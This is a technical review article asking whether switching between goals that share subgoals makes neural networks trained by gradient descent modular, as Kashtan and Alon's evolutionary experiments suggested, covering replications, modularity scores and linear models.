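# Do switching goals make networks trained by gradient descent modular? Replications of the modularly varying goals experiments

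## The evolutionary experiments and what a replication has to reproduce

A network is modular when its nodes form groups with many connections within each group and few between groups. Metabolism, gene regulation and animal brains are all modular to some degree, as are most things that engineers design. By default, simulated evolution mostly produces tangled networks in which every part affects every other part. Biologists have long argued about what the simulations leave out.

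In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed an answer in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*. When their environment changes, organisms tend to face old problems in a new combination. An animal in a strange habitat, for example, still has to find food and avoid predators. Kashtan and Alon imitated this by switching the goal of a simulated population of networks back and forth between combinations of the same few subgoals. The networks became modular, although the scoring did not reward modularity. Almost all neural networks in use today are trained by gradient descent, which works quite differently from simulated evolution, so the 2005 experiments could not show whether switching goals would make those networks modular too.

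### Networks, evolution and gradient descent

A neural network is a set of simple, connected computing units called neurons. In a feedforward network, the neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies every signal from the layer below by the weight of the connection that carries it, then adds up the results. A positive weight excites the neuron and a negative weight inhibits it. The neuron's output depends on whether, or how far, the sum exceeds a threshold. The first layer receives the input, such as the pixels of an image, and the last layer gives the answer. Training means finding weights that produce the right answers.

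A genetic algorithm looks for them by imitating natural selection. It starts with a population of random networks, each described by a genome, a string of symbols that encodes its wiring. The algorithm scores each network's performance on the task, called its fitness, then makes more copies of the fitter networks and alters the copies at random. A mutation changes the genome in one or two places, and crossover combines parts of two parents' genomes. Each cycle is called a generation, and the algorithm runs for thousands of generations.

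Gradient descent works on a single network. A loss function L measures how wrong the answers are, and for every weight w the method finds the slope ∂L/∂w, which tells how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. It then moves each weight a small step downhill:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Backpropagation uses the chain rule to compute all the slopes in one backward pass, from the output layer to the first. Unlike a mutation, which changes the network at random and is then kept or discarded by selection, a gradient step changes every weight that has a nonzero slope, in a direction determined by the error.

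Either method can run under a fixed goal, which never changes, or under modularly varying goals (MVG). Under MVG, the experimenter keeps switching between goals that combine the same subgoals in different ways, and holds each goal for a set time called the switching interval. Researchers hope that the network will develop one module for each subgoal. Such modularity is both structural (the connections form groups) and functional (the groups do different work). Kashtan and Alon quantified the structural modularity.

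### Q and Qm

Their starting point was Q, the score that Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan devised for finding communities in networks. For a given division of a network into modules,

Q = Σₛ [ lₛ / L − ( dₛ / 2L )² ]

The sum runs over the modules s. Here L is the total number of connections, not the loss, and lₛ is the number of connections with both ends in module s. A node's degree is its number of connections, and dₛ is the sum of the degrees in module s. The first term is the share of all connections that lie inside the module, and the second is the share expected by chance. If we cut every connection and rejoined the loose ends at random, a connection would have both ends in module s with probability of about (dₛ/2L)², because dₛ of the 2L ends are in that module.

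If the whole network counts as one module, Q is 1 − 1 = 0. If it is divided into two equal halves with no connections between them, Q is 2 × (½ − ¼) = ½. The network's Q is the highest value that any division of it gives, and a computer has to search for that division.

That search creates a difficulty. Even a random network has some division that looks good by luck, and in small, sparse networks luck goes a long way. Kashtan and Alon therefore rescaled the score:

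Qm = ( Q_real − Q_rand ) / ( Q_max − Q_rand )

Q_real is the Q of the network under study, Q_rand is the average Q of random networks in which every node keeps its degree, and Q_max is the highest Q that a network with those degrees can reach. Qm is 0 for a typical random network and 1 for the most modular network attainable. For example, if a network has a Q of 0.45, its random counterparts average 0.35 and the maximum is 0.65, then its Qm is 0.10/0.30, or about 0.33. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* (Kashtan, Parter and colleagues, 2009), a later paper from the same laboratory, treats values near zero as nonmodular and values above 0.3 as typical of modular networks.

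### The logic circuits

The first of the two experiments in the 2005 paper did not involve neural networks. It evolved electronic circuits that consisted entirely of NAND gates. A NAND gate outputs 0 when both its inputs are 1, and outputs 1 otherwise; with enough of them one can build any logical function. The circuits had four inputs, and their goal alternated every 20 generations between

(X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W)

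(X XOR Y) OR (Z XOR W)

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The two XORs are the shared subgoals, and only the operation that joins them changes.

The two goals disagree on eight of the sixteen possible inputs, those for which exactly one of the XORs is true. A circuit that has just perfected one goal therefore gets half the answers wrong after a switch, which is no better than chance. A modular circuit can recover by rewiring only its last few gates. An XOR takes four NAND gates, so such a circuit can use eight gates for the two XORs and then two more for an AND or three for an OR. A tangled circuit may need more rewiring, because gates that serve both XORs and the final operation are hard to change for one purpose without disrupting another.

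The evolved circuits had an average Qm of 0.12 under the fixed goal and 0.54 under MVG. The MVG populations also found perfect circuits sooner than the fixed-goal populations, even though they had two goals to satisfy. Once modular circuits had appeared, fitness recovered within a few generations of each switch. Kashtan and Alon's explanation is that repeated switching moves the population into a region of the space of possible networks that modular circuits occupy, where a good solution to one goal is close to a good solution to the other.

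Kashtan and Alon found that switching between goals with no subgoals in common did not produce modularity. The review *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012) reports that randomly varying goals also sped up evolution less than MVG did, and that in a follow-up study they sometimes did not speed it up at all.

Once the goal stopped switching, a population of modular circuits evolved back to nonmodular designs. The 2009 paper supplies the likely reason. On closely related goals, with the same kind of circuit, Kashtan and colleagues found that the modular solutions were on average one gate larger than the best nonmodular ones (12 gates against 11 in their main example). Each gate above ten reduced fitness by 0.05. Because the chance of reproducing was proportional to exp(30 × fitness), one extra gate cut a circuit's expected number of offspring by a factor of e^1.5, or about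 4.5. Under a fixed goal, selection therefore worked against modular circuits. They were also rare to begin with. The same researchers used an optimisation method without evolution to collect some 300 circuits that solved one of the goals perfectly, and the circuits' Qm values varied widely, so the task itself does not require a modular solution.

The 2009 experiments also indicate that related goals promote modularity when the same lineage meets them in turn, not merely when they exist in different places. Four local populations each had their own goal, all four goals drew on the same subgoals, and a tenth of each population migrated every generation. Average Qm was 0.16, about the same as with one goal everywhere (0.15). It rose to 0.40 when the experimenters wiped out a randomly chosen local population every 100 generations, so that migrants could recolonise the empty place. By tracing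 ancestors, they found that without extinctions a surviving lineage changed locality less than once in 10,000 generations, so it in effect lived under a fixed goal. With extinctions, it kept moving into emptied localities and faced one goal after another.

Crossover has no counterpart in gradient descent, but it matters little. Modularity still rose with extinctions when crossover was left out (0.42, against 0.09 for the same arrangement without extinctions), and Kashtan and colleagues report that adding crossover made no difference when goals varied in time, as in the 2005 experiments. This removes one reason to expect the effect to be peculiar to evolution, though others remain.

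### The retina task

Most later work copies the second 2005 experiment. Its input was a black-and-white image, four pixels wide and two high, which Kashtan and Alon called a retina. Certain patterns on the left four pixels counted as a left object, and a slightly different set on the right four counted as a right object. The network had to detect whether there was an object on both sides (L AND R) or, after a switch, on at least one side (L OR R). It had layers of 8, 4, 2 and 1 neurons.

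The design closely follows that of the circuit experiments. The subgoals are to recognise the left object and the right object, and when the goal switches, the correct answer flips for every image with an object on only one side. The networks reached an average Qm of 0.15 under the fixed goal and 0.35 under MVG. The typical MVG network had one module reading the left half of the retina, another reading the right half, and a small final part that combined their outputs. The changes at each switch occurred in this final part.

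The retina task also showed the effect, but the gap was 0.20, compared with 0.42 for the circuits, and the MVG networks were only just above the level that the laboratory later described as typical of modularity. Replications that use the retina task with gradient descent therefore start from the weaker of the two results.

### What the setup built in

Several features of these experiments have no equivalent in ordinary training by backpropagation, and any of them might have contributed to the outcome.

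One is the population, which for the retina networks numbered 600 and was divided into separate "islands", according to the notes on the paper in Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming. Every ten generations, each island sent copies of its 50 best networks to all the others, where they replaced networks that selection had eliminated. When the goal switched, any of the hundreds of variants that were already near a solution to the new goal could take over within a few generations. Gradient descent trains one network, which has to move from the old solution to the new one in small steps.

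The weights were also unusually coarse. Each connection in the retina networks was either +1 or −1, so the networks adapted by flipping, adding, moving or removing whole connections. Backpropagation needs continuous weights, which can shrink almost to zero without disappearing. This complicates measurement as well as learning, because Q in its original form counts connections and a network trained by backpropagation normally keeps all of them.

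The experiments also allowed each neuron at most two or three inputs. With fifteen neurons, that makes at most 45 connections. In a fully connected network of the same shape, each of the four neurons in the second layer would receive eight inputs. Under the limit, each neuron receives only some of the available inputs, and a neuron with three has a fair chance of receiving information from only one side of the retina. A fully connected neuron starts with information from both sides, so training has to remove the influence of one side for modules to form.

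Finally, the experiments penalized extra neurons or gates. The penalty kept the networks small under both fixed and switching goals, but in the circuits it also worked against the modular design when the goal was fixed, as the arithmetic above shows. Part of the difference between 0.12 and 0.54 may therefore come from the penalty lowering the fixed-goal score. Plain gradient descent has no such penalty, so training on a fixed goal discourages modular solutions less, though it doesn't obviously favor them.

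### Repeats by other groups

In 2022 Bushnaq, McDougall and Avery, working part-time in the AI Safety Camp research programme, tried to repeat the retina experiment with a genetic algorithm before moving on to gradient descent. They used the same image and the same two goals, but described the replication as having "mostly failed". Their networks were equally nonmodular under the fixed goal and under MVG, and varying the mutation rate, the population size and the way of selecting parents did not change the result.

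They wrote "mostly" for two reasons. They had implemented some parts of the original loosely, in particular by using a simpler rule for choosing parents than Kashtan and Alon did. They also had not tested the logic circuits, because the neural networks were easier to program. They didn't report how many runs they did, which makes it hard to tell how small an effect they could have missed.

They argued that an effect as general as the 2005 paper suggests should not depend on details like the choice of parents. Kashtan and colleagues, from the original laboratory, do report qualitatively similar results under several selection rules and mutation rates, though for circuits with extinctions and not for retina networks. But other details do seem to matter. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, concluded from earlier studies that MVG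 produces modularity only at certain frequencies of change, and that the effect can fail to appear in other types of network. A genetic algorithm that differs from the original in several ways could therefore fall outside the conditions under which MVG produces modularity without anyone noticing. The failure is evidence that the retina result is fragile, but weaker evidence that it was wrong, especially since Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, did get more modular networks from MVG in their own evolved version of the task, though the effect was weak when the goals switched too slowly.

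Bushnaq, McDougall and Avery offered two explanations but could not yet tell which was right. Their algorithm might have been unable to find the modular solutions. Alternatively, the regime might be the cause, because a population that repeatedly meets the same switch can evolve a non-modular network that is very good at that one switch and may adapt as fast as a modular one or faster. The second explanation led them to propose randomly sampled MVG (RMVG), in which goals rarely or never repeat.

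The circuit experiment has replicated slightly better, though the evidence is thin. An informal re-implementation, listed as *combinational* (2015) on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, evolves circuits towards the same AND and OR goals in 50 runs. According to its description, the results are comparable to those of Kashtan and Alon, but the description includes no modularity scores, so "comparable" may mean only that the runs found correct circuits. Later in 2022, the AI Safety Camp group was still inviting others to try the circuit experiment, and mentioned that Kashtan still had the original code and was willing to share it. No exact repeat with that code seems to have appeared since.

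*Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, a more distantly related study, also found a negative result. It simulated hosts evolving against parasites, with a target pattern of gene activity that kept alternating, and modularity did not evolve for any combination of parameters. Nor did it evolve when half of the pattern was kept out of the contest and only the other half alternated. The study was not meant as a replication, and its networks had no XORs or retina halves to separate, but its result makes it harder to believe that alternation with a stable part is enough by itself to produce modularity.

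### Three questions for a gradient-descent version

Given this record, a modularity score from a network trained by gradient descent means little unless we know whether the goals share subgoals, whether the network receives a goal cue (an input indicating which goal currently applies), and what the comparison network is.

MVG differs from other kinds of change in that its goals share subgoals, and the 2005 control with unrelated goals is the reason to require this in a replication. Experimenters can easily alternate between two tasks that use the same images and assume that the tasks share subgoals. In the retina task, they can write down the shared subgoals in advance and check afterwards whether any neuron computes them.

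The original networks received eight pixels, or four logical inputs, with no cue indicating which goal applied. The only sign of a switch was a fall in fitness. If a replication adds a ninth input to the retina task, set to 1 for AND and 0 for OR, the two goals become a single function of nine inputs, which one fixed set of weights can satisfy. The network then doesn't have to change when the goal switches, so it gains no advantage from being quick to rewire, and Kashtan and Alon's explanation depends on that advantage. A network with a cue may still be modular, but its modularity would need a different explanation.

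The 2005 result is a difference in modularity between networks evolved under switching goals and networks evolved under a fixed goal. The fixed-goal networks already scored 0.12 and 0.15, somewhat above the random networks used in the formula for Qm. Scoring higher than a random or untrained network may therefore show only that training creates structure, whether or not the goal switches. A replication needs to compare the switching-goal network with a fixed-goal network that has the same architecture and the same amount of training. If both score 0.35, switching has not increased modularity.

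## What a goal switch does to a network trained by gradient descent

Under MVG, the loss in the update rule depends on the goal that applies at the moment. If g(t) is the goal at training step t, each weight follows

w ← w − η · ∂L_g(t) / ∂w

Switching the goal changes the correct outputs but does not itself change the network's weights. The effect on subsequent training is easiest to follow in the retina task without a goal cue.

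### One switch, step by step

Let l be 1 when the left object is present and 0 when it is absent, and let r be defined the same way for the right object. AND and OR differ only on one-sided images, those with exactly one object. Suppose a network has learned AND and the goal switches to OR.

The output neuron computes a sum z and squashes it into p, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the answer is yes. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no questions, the slope of the loss with respect to z is p − y, where y is the correct answer. Before the switch, p is close to y for every image, so the slopes are close to zero. Just after the switch, one-sided images have p ≈ 0 and y = 1, which gives a slope of about −1. The slopes for all other images are still near zero, so the one-sided images alone drive the first steps. In *Dimensionless Controls of Plasticity Under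 Alternating Tasks*, Skriloff (2026) derives the general rule for two sets of yes-or-no labels, which is that subtracting one goal's gradient (the list of all its slopes) from the other's cancels out every input that has the same label under both goals.

Backpropagation then passes the error down through the layers. In an ideal modular network, one neuron outputs l, another outputs r, and the output neuron computes z = c(l + r) + b. The network answers AND when b = −1.5c and OR when b = −0.5c, so only b has to change, but gradient descent changes the other weights too. If half of the images are one-sided, the slope for b is −½. The slope for each of the two output weights is −¼, because only the images that activate its detector count, so these weights grow as well. Each detector also receives an error signal proportional to c and to how steeply its output responds to its input. Even images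 that contain only a right object push the left detector to fire more, although its low output on those images was already correct.

The detectors are safe from a goal switch if they are saturated, meaning so firmly on or off that small changes in their input hardly alter their output. If the goal switches before the detectors are saturated, each switch will disturb them, even in a network with a modular layout.

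Selection compares variants of a network and directly favours those that recover fastest after a goal switch. Gradient descent adjusts a single network, and each step depends only on the slopes of the error at the current weights under the current goal. How well the network would cope with a later switch does not affect that step.

Some forms of evolution differ less from gradient descent. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that training a network by small random mutations of its weights is equivalent to gradient descent with added noise. Kashtan and Alon used much larger mutations, which flipped or moved whole connections, and a large competing population. The kind of mutation may matter too. According to *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, modular goals produce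 modular structure when mutations multiply a connection's strength by a random number, but not when they add a random number to it. Multiplication keeps a near-zero connection near zero. Gradient descent changes weights by addition, which seems to be the wrong rule for modularity. In a network with several layers, however, the gradient for one weight is proportional to the weights above it, so weak paths also tend to change slowly.

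### Very fast switching

If the goal alternates between AND and OR at every step, the weights barely change from one step to the next, so two consecutive steps have almost the same effect as one step on the sum of the two losses. With squared error, minimising that sum means learning the average of the two targets.

| Objects present | AND | OR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left only | 0 | 1 | ½ |
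| Right only | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As formulas, AND is lr and OR is l + r − lr. Their average is (l + r)/2, because the product lr, the only term that depends on both halves of the image together, cancels. Very fast switching therefore trains the network to compute this average, in which the halves don't interact. Comparing the average with a threshold of ¾ gives AND, and a threshold of ¼ gives OR.

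Gradient descent may also average the goals when they switch less often. In *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification*, Jung, Cho and Yun (2025) studied linear classifiers trained for a fixed number of steps on each task in a repeating cycle. When no classifier could satisfy all the tasks at once, training converged to the minimum of the joint loss. Their proof covers only linear classifiers, and a retina network is not linear.

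Because the network averages the two goals, its output on one-sided images stays at ½, which is no better than a coin toss under either goal. Skriloff derives a limit on how well any network without a cue can do. If each goal is scored by e^(−loss), so that 1 is perfect, and d is the share of inputs on which the goals disagree, the product of the two scores cannot exceed 4^(−d). When half of the images are one-sided, a network that does equally well on both goals therefore scores at most about 0.71 on each.

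In the fast limit, the average of AND and OR is (l + r)/2, a sum of a left part and a right part that two modules could compute separately. The interaction term lr cancels for this pair of goals, but not for every pair that shares the same two subgoals. If AND alternates with XOR, which is l + r − 2lr, the average is (l + r − lr)/2, or half of OR, and the interaction remains. A network trained only on AND can also compute l + r and apply a threshold. Fast switching narrows the choice of solutions because it fixes the output for one-sided images at ½, whereas AND only requires it to be low.

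A more basic problem is that a separable target does not guarantee separate hidden neurons. Suppose that a depends only on the left pixels and b only on the right ones, and that the target is 2a² + 2b². One hidden neuron could compute a² and another b². But because

(a + b)² + (a − b)² = 2a² + 2b²

two neurons that each read both halves do equally well, since their cross terms cancel at the output. Once the output is right, the loss has no slope that would turn the tangled version into the separated one. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, show that a cost on connection strengths can even make the tangled solution the better one for a single separable goal. Very fast switching thus permits modules in the retina task, but something else would have to favour them.

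### Very slow switching

At the opposite extreme, the goal switches only after the loss has levelled off. Training is then a series of fixed-goal runs, each starting from the final weights of the previous one, so modularity should be about the same as under a fixed goal. In the model of Kashtan and colleagues, too, a system whose goals switch very slowly behaves as if its goal were constant.

Slow switching causes forgetting. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, trained small networks to tell two handwritten digits apart and then moved on to another pair. When all the tasks shared the same two outputs, as they do in a retina network without a cue, accuracy on the old pair fell in one run from 99% to about 16% within tens of steps. The average drop over many pairs was 35 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points when each pair had its own outputs.

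The retina task differs from these because its two goals give contradictory labels to every image with an object on only one side. A network without a cue to the current goal must therefore lose the old answers for those images in order to give the new ones, whereas a good enough network could remember both pairs of digits. Low accuracy on the old retina goal therefore doesn't show that the network has lost its detectors. To find out, an experimenter has to test whether some part of the network still recognises a left object.

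Whether a switching interval is fast or slow depends on the learning rate, because a network with a higher learning rate changes more in the same number of steps. Skriloff tested this in 9,720 training runs in which networks alternated, without a cue, between two sets of labels for the 128 possible strings of seven bits. For a given level of disagreement between the labels, the product of learning rate and switching interval, ηT, largely determined how near the networks came to doing well on both goals at once. They learned neither set well when the product was too small, and learned the current set but lost the other when it was too large. For strongly conflicting labels, the best values were about 0.005 to 0.02, which at a learning rate of 0.01 means a switch every step or two. Longer intervals were better when the labels agreed more. Skriloff did not build the label sets from shared subgoals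 or measure modularity, so the runs show which intervals are too short or too long for learning both goals, but not how switching between those limits affects network structure.

### The argument from fewer parameters

If modularity helps, it should do so at intermediate intervals between goal switches, when the network has just enough time to adapt. Bushnaq, McDougall and Avery call a change of goal modular if a network that solves the old goal and one that solves the new goal can have the same weights everywhere except inside a single module. In the retina task, this module is the small part that combines l and r. They argued that a typical non-modular solution would have to change nearly all its weights. If the module contains a tenth of the weights, the modular network has to search only a tenth as many dimensions, so it should adapt much faster.

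The size of the speedup depends on the training method. Near a good solution, the speed of gradient descent depends on the condition number, the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature of the loss. Bushnaq, McDougall and Avery guessed that this ratio grows at a rate somewhere between the square root of the number of weights and the number of weights. If so, a tenfold reduction in the number of weights would make adaptation about three to ten times faster. They expected a larger speedup further from a solution, where training can stall on plateaus.

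A large network often needs only a tenth of its weights to solve either goal. Under their definition, any two goals would then count as a modular change, since the solutions need to differ only in that tenth. We would have to discard the unused weights before applying the definition. The argument also conflates the weights that have to change with the weights that do change. In the example of the ideal modular network, gradient descent moves the output weights and perhaps the detectors, although changing b would have been enough.

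Still, there is evidence that a network's internal layout affects how fast gradient descent adapts it to a new goal. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports an experiment in which networks learned addition and then subtraction, which uses the same internal components but combines them differently. Some networks computed addition in a concentrated circuit, while others distributed the computation more widely. The concentrated networks reached 90% accuracy on subtraction after 640 epochs (passes through the training data) and the distributed ones after 1,540. New networks trained from scratch needed 1,410, so the distributed networks gained nothing from having learned addition first. When both kinds were derived from the same trained network, the concentrated ones still adapted faster, in 608 epochs against 1,052.

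This result is close to what the argument predicts, but a concentrated circuit is not the same thing as a set of modules, and the learning rule concentrated the circuits, not a history of switching goals. The result concerns how a suitable layout helps a network that already has it. *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (2026) also concerns this benefit. Its networks, which were built with separate parts, stayed accurate while training went from one task to another and back. The separation shaped what they learned internally only in some regimes, mainly when their internal representations had few dimensions.

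### Tuning to a single switch

Bushnaq, McDougall and Avery proposed RMVG because of an objection that also applies to this argument. Repeating the same switch may favour a non-modular network that happens to need even less rewiring for that switch than a modular network does.

The work of Clune, Mouret and Lipson, who had also evolved networks under a fixed goal, led them to this. The review *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes how selection for performance alone produced non-modular networks that adapted slowly to new environments. When Clune and colleagues added a connection cost, they obtained modular networks that adapted faster to a single switch from AND to OR. Those networks had not been exposed to the switch before, so they could not have been tuned to it.

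In the retina task, it is easy to find a tangled network of the kind the objection requires. A network can compute l + r from hidden neurons that mix the two halves, with cross terms that cancel as in the example with squares. Its output threshold alone determines whether it computes AND or OR, so it can switch goals by changing that one number, as the ideal modular network would. The retina goals therefore reward having the sum ready at the output neuron, which a network can do without separating the two halves in its hidden layers.

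Networks trained by gradient descent can adapt to a repeated sequence. *Reawakening knowledge* (2024) describes large networks trained on the same documents in a fixed cycle. They forgot each document, then began to recover it before it reappeared. Their weights evidently came to reflect the order of the cycle, which does not help with any other order.

Ratier-Werbin, Lozano and Ruiz-García (2026), in *Dynamical Batching*, measured more directly how repetition affects the weights. They trained small networks to sort points into three classes, and every 320 steps they shifted the emphasis to the next class by giving it most of the examples. In these networks, 19% of the weights accounted for 80% of the variation between the class-emphasised states, compared with 32% for the ordinary fluctuations of networks trained with an even mixture. In a network with ten times as many hidden neurons, the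 figures were 3% and 15%. The weights involved were also more often the same from one cycle to the next.

Cycling therefore confined the change to fewer weights, as expected from the fewer-parameters argument. But Ratier-Werbin and colleagues state that these weights are "not a set of class-specific modules", and their result is equally consistent with the objection, since a network tuned to one cycle would show the same pattern. Their classes also never contradicted one another, unlike AND and OR, and they did not test whether cycling through arbitrary groups of examples would have the same effect.

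RMVG draws its goals from a large set, which would remove the opportunity for tuning, but the fast limit would still apply. If the goal changes at every step, the network learns the average of the whole set, and whether that average separates into parts depends on how the experimenter chose the goals.

### Does gradient descent reward readiness to switch?

Both the argument and the objection assume that training favours networks that adapt quickly. Selection favours them directly. To a first approximation, gradient descent does not, because each step only lowers the current loss. However, taking the steps one after another does have a smaller effect.

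Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, worked it out while explaining their algorithm Reptile. Reptile looks for starting weights from which a network can learn a new task in a few steps. It repeatedly picks a task, trains on it briefly and moves the starting weights part of the way towards the result. To see where the effect comes from, take one step on a loss L₁ and then one on L₂. Let g₁ and g₂ be the two gradients at the starting weights, and let H₂ be the Hessian of L₂, the table of how each of its slopes changes as each weight changes. The first step moves the weights by −ηg₁, so by the time of the second step the gradient of L₂ is no longer g₂ but roughly g₂ − ηH₂g₁. The total movement is

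Δw ≈ −η ( g₁ + g₂ − η H₂g₁ )

If both orders are equally common, the last term averages out to half the gradient of g₁·g₂, multiplied by η. The dot product g₁·g₂ is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions and negative when they conflict. On average, then, the two steps go downhill on

L₁ + L₂ − (η/2) g₁·g₂

and slightly favour weights at which the gradients agree. Where they agree, a step that helps with one loss also helps with the other.

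The effect is weak. At a learning rate η of 0.01, the dot product is multiplied by only 0.005. Nichol and colleagues show that the dot product's weight relative to the ordinary gradient grows in proportion to both the learning rate and the number of steps. Counting the pairs of steps in a cycle with T steps on each goal gives a factor of ηT/2, which contains the same product, ηT, that governed Skriloff's runs. Longer intervals therefore strengthen the effect, but the approximation holds only while ηT is small, so it does not apply to slow switching.

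Nichol and colleagues derived the term for successive batches of examples from the same task, where agreement between gradients means that the network is learning something general about that task. The algebra also holds for different tasks, but there "favouring agreement" means favouring it more than joint training does, as Dherin (2023) explains in *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning*. A single step on both losses at once has a slight bias towards weights at which the gradients conflict, and taking the steps in turn removes that bias. Separate steps still favour weights at which each task's gradient is small, and they add a term called the Lie bracket, which depends on the order of the tasks and changes sign when they are swapped. Kwapong checked the formula for the bracket on real networks and found that, for learning rates up to 0.01, the predicted gap between the two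 orders was within about 1% of the measured one.

The retina task shows why none of this needs to produce modules. At the compromise that fast switching leads to, the network outputs ½ for one-sided images and correct answers for the rest. Let J be the list of how strongly z responds to each weight, averaged over the one-sided images, and let d again be their share of all images. By the rule p − y, the gradient is (d/2)J for AND and −(d/2)J for OR. These gradients are exactly opposed whether or not the network is modular, and their dot product is −(d²/4)|J|². The dot product can rise only if J gets smaller, which means the output responds less to changes in the weights.

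Shrinking J does nearly the opposite of preparing the network for a switch. The first step after a switch lowers the loss by about η times the squared length of the gradient, so a network with a small J recovers more slowly. One entry of J cannot shrink, because z always changes one for one with the output threshold b. If the pressure to shrink J had its full effect, changes in the threshold would account for more and more of each switch, while the other weights stayed the same. This would confine the switch to very few weights, but the hidden neurons could still mix the two halves of the image.

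Nichol and colleagues point out that ordinary training on small batches also produces this term, since successive batches have different gradients. A network trained on a fixed goal in small batches would therefore face a version of the same pressure.

They also informally offer a second, geometric explanation. Each task has its own set of ideal weights, and a network that moves alternately towards one set and the other should end up where the two sets are close together. This comes nearest to a reward for readiness, because the network then has only a short way to go after each switch. The explanation resembles the one Kashtan and Alon gave for their own results, but without a population. In Ratier-Werbin and colleagues' experiments, the distance between the networks' class-emphasised states fell from 2.9 to 0.64 during training, but the drift of ordinary training also fell over the same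 period, from about 1.6 to 0.24.

Even if gradient descent settles where the solutions are close together, it may get there without forming modules. In the ideal retina network, b has to change from −1.5c to −0.5c, a distance of c. The network can reduce that distance by making its output weights smaller, though this also makes its answers less confident.

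## Two linear models of learning under switching goals

In a linear network, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, with no threshold, so we can calculate exactly where gradient descent ends up when the goal keeps switching. Kashtan and colleagues did this in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* for goals that a single set of weights can satisfy, or nearly satisfy. Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, studied contradictory tasks, using a network with a few fast-changing variables that can switch parts of it on and off.

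### A matrix that learns from pairs

In the 2009 model, an N × N matrix A evolves. It turns a list v of N inputs into a list Av of N outputs, and the entry a_ij is the strength of the connection from input j to output i. The inputs might represent the amounts of different nutrients around a cell, and the outputs the activity of the genes that process them. As a neural network, A is a single layer of connections with no hidden neurons.

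A goal is a set of k inputs, each with its required output. If the inputs are the columns of a matrix V and the required outputs are the columns of U, the fitness is

F(A) = F₀ − ‖AV − U‖² − ε‖A‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries. The constant F₀ is the benefit of perfect performance, the next term penalises wrong outputs, and the last is a small connection cost. The matrix then changes according to

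dA/dt = r · ∂F/∂A

Kashtan and colleagues call this hill climbing, and interpret r as the rate at which useful mutations arise and spread. It is gradient ascent on F, which is the same as gradient descent on the squared error plus ε‖A‖², a penalty known in machine learning as weight decay. It differs from ordinary training only in taking infinitely small steps and using all the pairs of the current goal at once. The equations include no population or randomness, although the paper reports similar results with genetic algorithms. So the original laboratory had already obtained modularity from switching goals in 2009, using a form of gradient descent to train a very simple linear network.

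A matrix is modular here if it is block-diagonal, meaning that the inputs and outputs fall into matching groups and all connections between groups are zero. On the Qm scale, a diagonal matrix scores 1, modular matrices typically score above 0.2, and non-modular ones score around 0. A goal is modular if some block-diagonal matrix satisfies it. In the basic version of MVG, the same block-diagonal matrix satisfies every goal, so a switch changes which examples the network has to get right but not the function behind them. In the 2005 experiments, a switch changed the function itself.

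### A two-by-two illustration

The paper's smallest example shows the effect of this difference. The simplified version here leaves out the connection cost and starts with every weight at zero.

Suppose A must map (1, 1) to itself. For the first output, the loss is (a₁₁ + a₁₂ − 1)². Its slope is the same for both weights, so gradient descent raises them together. With a learning rate of 0.1, each goes from 0 to 0.2, 0.32, 0.392 and so on, towards 0.5. The second row does the same, and the result is

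| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

This matrix is not modular because each output depends on both inputs. The two inputs always had the same value during training, so nothing in the data indicated which output should depend on which input.

Now let the goal switch, so that A must map (1, −1) to itself. The loss for the first output becomes (a₁₁ − a₁₂ − 1)², and its slopes for the two weights are equal and opposite. As a₁₁ rises, a₁₂ falls by the same amount. Their sum stays at 1, so the old goal remains satisfied throughout. Training stops at a₁₁ = 1 and a₁₂ = 0, and the second row ends at 0 and 1:

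| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Output 2 | 0 | 1 |

This is the identity matrix, which is modular. If the first goal returns, the weights do not change, because the identity satisfies both goals. Training on both pairs at once leads to the same matrix, since it is the only one with zero error on both. Alternating between the pairs is therefore unnecessary for learning this matrix, although the second pair is required.

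One switch is enough here because the two inputs are perpendicular. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022), Evron, Moroshko and colleagues analysed the general case, in which training converges on each task before the next begins. Each run moves the weights to the nearest point that solves the current task. If some weights solve all the tasks, no run moves the network further from the smallest-norm solution. Suppose the second goal is to map (1, 0) to itself instead. The unwanted weight a₁₂ is then 0.5 after the first stretch on (1, 1), 0.25 after the second and 0.125 after the third. It approaches zero more slowly when the inputs are more nearly parallel, and Evron and colleagues note that the approach can be arbitrarily slow.

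### Where the modularity comes from

A small change to the example shows that switching does not itself favour modules. Let the goals be to map (1, 1) to (2, 0) and (1, −1) to (0, 2). A diagonal matrix can satisfy either goal alone, but no diagonal matrix satisfies both. Gradient descent again needs only one switch, and arrives at

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output 2 | 1 | −1 |

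in which every output depends on every input. Kashtan and colleagues mention such cases themselves: when the goals happen to share a non-modular solution, switching leads quickly to that. They also prove that the blocks of the final matrix match the blocks in the table of correlations between inputs and outputs, pooled over all the goals. The network is modular because the function it has to learn is modular and the goals together supply enough examples to determine that function.

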